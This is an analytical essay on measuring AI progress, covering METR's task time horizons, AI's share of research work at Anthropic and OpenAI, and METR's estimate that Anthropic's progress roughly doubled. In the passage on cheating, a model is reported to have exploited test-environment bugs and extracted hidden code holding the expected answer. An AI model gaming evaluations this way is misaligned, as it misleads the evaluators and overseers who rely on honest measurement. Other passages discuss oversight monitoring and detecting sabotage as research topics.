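The first row doesn't change because METR could not easily retest the oldest models and reused their earlier scores. In the other two rows the doubling time fell by about a fifth, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new suite is better overall. The new suite may well be better, but a change of tasks can make progress look about a fifth faster or slower.

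Measured horizons rose quickly after that. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the new suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Even METR's staff found the growth in task length hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her central forecast in January was a task length of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she guessed more than 100 hours.

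METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A horizon of about a working week falls between Cotra's two guesses, although METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks.

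### When will agents reach a working month?

A working month is about 167 hours (a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve), which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from May 2026, agents would be able to complete tasks that take a working month in about 24 months, in spring 2028, if task length doubles every seven months, or in about 15 months, in summer 2027, if it doubles every 131 days.

If the calculation instead starts from the November figure, with a working week of 40 hours, only 2.1 doublings remain. They would take about seven months at the newest rate, until summer 2027, or 14 months at the original rate, until early 2028.

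One more measurement can do very little to settle which trend is right. The top of the Mythos Preview interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about a year of growth at the 131-day rate and 19 months at the seven-month rate.

Suppose the 131-day and seven-month trends start from the same known horizon, and later readings have errors as large as those for Mythos Preview, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A reading exactly on the faster trend would be only 1.4 times as probable under that trend as under the slower one after six months, and 3.4 times as probable after a year.

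Two measurements still give a very uncertain growth rate. If the time horizon grew from 16 hours in May to 40 in November, that would mean it doubled about every five months. But if the true figure in May was 8.5 hours, it doubled in under three months, and if the true figure was 55, it did not grow.

The trend across many models is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because many errors affect all the models alike. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about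 five months of growth at the 131-day rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's strongest professionals attempted the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Too few long tasks

The wide intervals come mainly from a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The suite was nearing the point where it could no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

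METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release, and METR warns on its results page that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR is responding by building harder tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. The November update then added tasks much longer than any in the old suite. But timing several experts on a month-long project would be slow and expensive, so METR will probably have to rely on more estimates.

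A small number of tasks also makes the measure easier to distort. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a laboratory could have trained on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR partly tested for this by removing the tasks it had published in full, about 15 per cent of the suite. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most 50 per cent horizons stayed about the same, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent because the model had done very well on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. METR thinks those scores are legitimate. These results are reassuring about leaked answers, but they don't rule out laboratories concentrating on the kinds of work that METR tests.

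Cheating by models has become a bigger problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and in one case extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if runs with cheating are counted as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is about 20 months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

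### Reliability and messy work

A 50 per cent success rate is far too low for many uses. An engineer can test software and throw away a bad version, but a hospital or an army may not notice a mistake until it has done harm. The 80 per cent horizon is closer to what such organisations need, and METR says it has followed a very similar trend to the 50 per cent horizon.

Some readers of METR's data thought the 50 and 80 per cent trends had begun to diverge in early 2026. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, one commenter wrote that the 80 per cent horizon had grown quickly up to OpenAI's o3 model and then slowed to its earlier rate, while the 50 per cent horizon had not slowed. Measurement error could explain at least part of this divergence. METR found that errors in the human completion times tend to lower 80 per cent horizons and, for the most capable models, raise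 50 per cent ones. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, although METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. An official who saw only the 50 per cent trend in those months could easily have overestimated how fast reliable capability was growing.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, they have clear criteria for success, and a program can mark them. METR compares its human professionals to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects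 that inference, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs.

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work, but defends its measure by pointing to similar exponential growth it has found in other fields. This evidence is limited because METR's main comparison excludes fields in which the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether agents succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR excluded video understanding for this reason, and that another team found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

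Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the claimed growth in task horizons as well as their level. He compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's work with AI. For the same models at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times Google's. When he instead uses the best model of early September, with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 and 177, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

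METR already expected a large gap in level, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements. His evidence on growth is a stronger challenge to METR's defence. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months is only about one doubling on the recent trend, so the slower growth could be a temporary lull or reflect a change in the work that staff gave to the models. If it lasted through 2027, it would be good evidence that governments can learn little about ordinary work from rising benchmark horizons.

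METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have made models better at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is easiest where a computer can check the answer, which is not the case for choosing a research direction.

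### Steady or accelerating?

METR fits an exponential trend because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also saw no sign of the levelling off that a logistic trend would imply. The doubling time has clearly shortened since then. It may be shortening steadily, or it may have dropped once, leaving a steeper exponential trend.

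*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* favours a single, temporary step up in the growth rate. It suggests that companies made unusually quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and that the seven-month doubling time will probably return in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of their computing power. The November figure of 3.6 months does not show this slowdown yet. It is also no shorter than the 89 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2024, so it does not show further acceleration either. Allowing for the change of tasks, a single step to a steeper exponential fits the evidence best so far.

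One prominent forecast of faster-than-exponential growth has already proved too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a curve on which the 80 per cent horizon reached about four hours by the end of that year. In August, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was only 25 minutes. By mid-January 2026, the longest 50 per cent horizon that METR had measured was about five hours, which would normally correspond to an 80 per cent horizon of around one hour.

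A gentler bend would be much harder to spot. Suppose the horizon starts at 40 hours. On one path it doubles every 131 days. On the other, the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Time from start | Steady doubling | Shortening doublings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 105 hours | 107 hours | 1.02 |
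| 12 months | 280 hours | 340 hours | 1.2 |
| 18 months | 730 hours | 1,400 hours | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 1,900 hours | 8,600 hours | 4.5 |

The interval for Mythos Preview ran from roughly half the central value to more than three times that value. With errors of that size, a single reading could not distinguish the two paths in the first year, and even at 18 months it would be weak evidence. A series of doublings, each clearly shorter than the last, would be better evidence if measured on one fixed suite with plenty of long tasks, at both 50 and 80 per cent success. In the example, the fifth doubling takes 86 days instead of 131. METR could detect a change like that if it tested many models on the same tasks, but it has had to keep replacing its tasks because models get too good at them.

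Even a clear bend in the trend might come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI systems. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether there is another range of about equally hard tasks among those that take weeks or months. If there is, the horizon will rise sharply when models reach it, whether AI progress is slow or fast.

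Cotra argues that a team can divide a month-long software project into pieces, while debugging a single failing test is hard to share out because each step depends on the last. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces, and together they might keep going on work of almost any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project rely on a shared sense of the whole that is difficult to write down. But it could work for many software projects, and the length of task a single agent can complete would then be a much less meaningful measure.

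Nguyen and Fithian's partial check is to plot each model's estimated ability (α in the formula) beside its horizon. After rescaling, the two have risen almost exactly together on the January suite. If the horizon bent upward while estimated ability stayed on trend, the likely cause would be a stretch of tasks that get longer without getting much harder. A bend in both would be much stronger evidence for a fast world, though it could still come from a burst of spending on chips or a new training method. The AI Futures Project has turned to more direct evidence. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought its forecasts forward because of METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic.

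## How much of AI research do AI systems now do?

At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code and leads about a quarter of the work on new models. It is far less certain how much this speeds up the company's research. For national strategy, the speed of research matters most, and a laboratory could hand much of its work to AI without its research becoming several times faster.

AI research automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do. Claims about it usually rely on one of three numbers: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research tasks that AI completes with little supervision, or the resulting gain in researchers' output. People often quote one as if it were another. The share of code is the easiest to measure but the least useful for judging the speed of research.

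### Code

Anthropic put AI's share of its code at over 80 per cent by May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an earnings call early that year in which Google said AI generated 50 per cent of its new code. Google's share has probably risen since. The two companies may also count differently, since a company can measure lines of code or accepted changes, and can include or leave out discarded code.

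AI can write a high share of code while raising productivity only a little. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week and still does, while AI adds 4,000 lines of tests, charts and one-off scripts. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code, but the gain depends entirely on how useful those 4,000 lines are. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Models have improved a lot since then, so the guess may now be too low, but the reason for it still applies.

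Research also involves much besides coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes research engineers from research scientists. Engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running. Scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. A figure for code therefore covers only part of the engineers' work and almost none of the scientists'.

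### Tasks done with little supervision

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it had reached AL5.

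To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several degrees of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned its level. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to grade how the company uses that product. If the grading model underestimated how much checking people do, the index would be higher as a result.

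The scale may also exaggerate how sudden the change was. A task counts as AI-led only once people have moved to supervising it, so a single better model could make many kinds of task AI-led in the same month. Even so, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the method.

Anthropic's central monitoring suggests how light supervision can be. An automatic system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

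OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI does not publish a single percentage for how much of its research AI does, but by mid-August its agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year.

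Running time and spending measure how much agents work, and both rise even when that work goes into a hopeless idea. OpenAI also gave two figures that are more informative about automation. Over roughly the first half of 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by type of work.

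METR's task horizon had reached about a working week by November, but the first of these figures shows that agents on OpenAI's real projects often needed help with half a day's work. The comparison is inexact because models have improved since July, and a researcher may step in to change the goal rather than to correct a mistake. It still suggests that agents with a long task horizon can need a good deal of human steering.

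### Measured speed and believed speed

Measuring how much AI helps requires comparing work done with it to similar work done without it. In the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran between February and June 2025, AI slowed programmers down, but they thought it had sped them up. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use it. On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it (95 per cent confidence interval: 102 to 139), and the developer thought it had taken about 80.

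METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent, with an interval from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. For the 47 new recruits, AI shortened tasks by 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. Some people online presented the 18 per cent as METR's new finding, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), but METR considers the data very weak evidence of how large the gain is.

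The trial had become hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR told them to do the work by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

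Holding back tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three. With AI, all ten take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31 per cent. If the developer keeps the three best tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

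Agents also made task times harder to measure, because a developer who starts one agent and works on something else while it runs cannot easily say how long the first task took. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, and it concludes in a progress report from the same period that recent models do speed developers up materially.

METR has considered several other designs, each with its own drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent selective submission, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to join. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so this indicator becomes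 less reliable as governments' need for it grows.

### Why automating 80 per cent of the work may not make research five times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do the tasks that used to fill 80 of them. If AI did those tasks instantly and nobody had to check the results, the project would take 20 days. Automating 80 per cent of the work can therefore make the project at most five times faster. If AI needs 10 days for its part and people need another 10 to check it, the project takes 40 days, which is two and a half times faster.

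More generally, let f be the fraction of the work that AI takes over, and s the number of times faster that part becomes once checking is included. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work AI takes over | Speed-up if that part takes no time | Speed-up if that part goes four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
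| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

If checking and running time limit AI to doing its share of the work four times faster, research as a whole cannot go more than four times faster, even when almost everything is automated. If AI's share takes no time, most of the speedup comes at the very end, when the last few human tasks are automated. Chan and colleagues point out that one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress while every measure showed heavy automation. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the measures.

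The formula also depends on the share of working time, which may be very different from the share of tasks. If the 80 per cent of tasks that AI can do used to take up only half of working time, the maximum speed-up is 2. If the 26 per cent in Anthropic's index were a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly, research would go 1.35 times faster, plus any gain from Claude's help with the rest.

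Some bottlenecks do not depend on people's time, such as the ten days an experiment must run on a cluster of chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink, and says growth in its own computing power is one reason its researchers now run more experiments. A better researcher, human or AI, can partly reduce the need for computing power by choosing better experiments or finding smaller ones that answer the same question.

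How much this speeds up overall progress is one of the main disagreements about automation. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos made its staff about four times as productive, but estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It offers a guess that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough, and would expect transformative AI much sooner if the fourfold gain were real. If staff surveys could be trusted, a reported fourfold or fivefold gain would be strong evidence of fast progress on Redwood's numbers, but compatible with slow progress on Anthropic's.

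### Which measures lead, and who holds them

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Four concern human oversight, such as how often AI-made work turns out to have defects and whether a company's checks would catch an AI that sabotaged an experiment. The other ten relate to how much of the research AI does or how fast that research is progressing. Among these ten, test results can give early warning of automation, because a model must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over, while most of the others record automation that has already happened.

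| Metric | Leads or lags | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Leads | Companies and outside testers |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Leads | Outside researchers can collect it, but at high cost |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Lags | Companies, though outsiders can estimate it |
| Staff views of their own productivity | Lags | Companies |
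| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Lags | Companies, which would consider it very sensitive |
| How researchers spend their time | Lags | Companies |
| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Lags | Companies, though outsiders can estimate headcount |
| How computing power is divided between uses | Lags | Companies, with rough public estimates |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Lags | Companies |
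| What AI may do without human approval | May lead slightly | Companies |

The leading measures are also the furthest from real research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the benchmark was too easy to be useful. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

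Several of the lagging measures are ambiguous. Headcount may not fall as AI automates research, because people may become more valuable while a few human tasks slow everything else down. A company close to full automation could therefore still be hiring. Computing's share of research spending will rise if AI replaces staff, but also if chips become more expensive or a company starts an unusually large training run.

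How a company divides its computing power looks like a more promising indicator. If the computing used to run models for its own researchers rises much faster than the computing used to serve customers, automation of research is a better explanation than company growth. A rise in internal use alone could just mean that the company is growing. Companies already track their computing closely, so this figure would not be very hard to produce, but it would reveal a lot to competitors.

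A company that fears regulation might also understate how much it has automated, and outsiders can rarely check. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company to verify measures such as its automation index. If they can publish their findings, governments will have a much better basis for comparing laboratories.

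### An explosion or a plateau?

Better data might not settle the argument. In July 2025, CSET held a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues traced this disagreement to different ideas of how automation works.

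In the scenario Toner and colleagues call an "explosion", gains compound. AI might at first make researchers 20 per cent more productive, then ten times, then a hundred times, because faster research also removes the obstacles to automating the remaining work. In their "fizzle" scenario, AI still takes over more of the work, but each advance needs so much extra research or computing that capabilities level off early. In a scenario based on Amdahl's law, some tasks resist automation, and the whole process can go only as fast as people can do them. In an "expanding pie" scenario, people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress might then be very fast, with people still at the centre of it.

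Each camp can fit the same observation into its own account. If AI came to lead 60 per cent of research work at Anthropic next year, people who expect an explosion would say that every task AI takes over speeds up the automation of the others. People who expect a plateau would say that AI has been taking the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so a rapid rise only means that laboratories will reach the difficult ones sooner. Both camps can also explain disappointing results. At the time of the workshop, models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. One side could treat that as a sign of limited general intelligence, and the other as a fault in the software connecting the model to the computer.

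A rising share of automated work is therefore only weak evidence of a fast world, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. For example, a 60 per cent share might occur in 90 per cent of fast futures and 70 per cent of slow ones (again, illustrative numbers). A government that saw this share would raise its estimate of the chance of a fast world from 30 per cent to only 36 per cent.

Some readings should be harder to explain away. Toner and colleagues order research tasks from engineering through running experiments and coming up with ideas to strategy and leadership, and suggest tracking how quickly AI moves up these levels. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels at the time, and they warn that evidence about those levels may appear only shortly before full automation. OpenAI's figures for planning and human intervention are a start. If agents began to do most of the planning and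 rarely needed help with tasks lasting weeks, few human bottlenecks would remain to support the case for a plateau. If the overall pace of progress still didn't rise after that, it would be hard to reconcile with predictions of an explosion.

Toner and colleagues also question how much automated AI research would change outside AI laboratories. An AI system excellent at improving AI might need a lot of new data before it could run a factory well. In many fields, even the best experts have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Some workshop participants thought that AI able to do AI research would be capable of nearly everything else too, while others expected each new field to require a large effort. If the second group is right, a country could have a large lead in AI research and still need a serious adoption policy to get much economic benefit from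 it.

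## Is AI progress accelerating, and will the acceleration continue?

AI progress has probably accelerated at one leading company, Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own. The evidence on whether the acceleration will continue is much weaker. That depends on whether better models speed up research more than the growing difficulty of each new advance slows it down.

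### Measuring pace with a capability index

In the method for building indexes such as the ECI that Ho, Denain and colleagues published as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the steepness is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark should score 73 per cent, and a model 40 points above it should score 98 per cent. Another 10 points of ability would raise that score only to 99 per cent, so the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks to keep measuring progress.

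If an analyst plots the ability of each leading model against its date and fits a line, the slope is the pace of progress in points per year. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the useful number is the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one, which doesn't depend on that size. But the ratio does depend on the points being evenly spaced. If points at the top of the scale were easier to gain than points lower down, progress would seem to accelerate even if nothing about the research had changed.

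A common way to estimate a change of pace is to fit a line with one bend in it:

ability = s + b × (time) + c × (time since the bend)

The last term is zero before the bend. The old pace is b, the new pace is b + c, and the speed-up is (b + c) / b.

The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on where the analyst puts the bend in the trend line. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates for several positions. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Very few models came after the later bend, and one of them was an unusually large improvement.

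A laboratory produces only a handful of leading models a year, so any recent slope depends on a few points. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and the new one is 30, a true speed-up of 2. If an analyst has three models spread over six months and the latest score is 4 points too high, the estimated speed-up is 2.5. With five models spread over a year, the same mistake gives 2.2. (These numbers are illustrative.)

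### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try them.

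METR's main measure was the AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the ECI. It compared the pace since October 2025 with the earlier pace.

| What METR estimated | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI scores, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same measure with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

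A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The interval around this estimate understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

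METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores the better guide. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks, or a comparatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025, could have inflated its estimate.

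Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. To put them on the same timeline as released models, METR dated each one from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

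AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR considers the link to broader work uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation, and not everyone on the team agreed on the overall figure of two.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

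METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If that share applied to the AECI estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7.

EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight because people voted with emoji and without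 much thought.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a twelvefold gain for researchers can be consistent with a twofold gain in progress. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capability grows through better software and more computing power for training. If software used to provide half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double, or two and a half times as fast if it used to provide two-thirds.

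Finding better software takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important and uses a standard economic formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate of the labour increase needed today to about tenfold, though she considers this figure very uncertain.

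Redwood Research had guessed that a fourfold gain in labour would make progress 1.75 times faster, close to the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI's share. Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling progress would take a fortyfold gain now looks hard to defend, because it would mean that a twelvefold gain falls well short of doubling progress and that AI could hardly have caused most of the acceleration. The agreement between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve is encouraging but weak, because Cotra's comes from a very simple model and the staff gave theirs using emoji.

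### The missing evidence

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

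Outsiders therefore have to take much of the overall judgement on trust. METR had good reasons to be candid, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

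The hidden evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The published estimates deserve more weight than the staff polls, but a government that can legally ask for the full evidence should do so before it changes strategy on the basis of the twofold figure.

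### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models, already included a trigger for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the trigger requires overall capability to be growing, or about to grow, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. It also requires AI automation to be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

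Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the speed-up had reached a factor of two. The private version of the same risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

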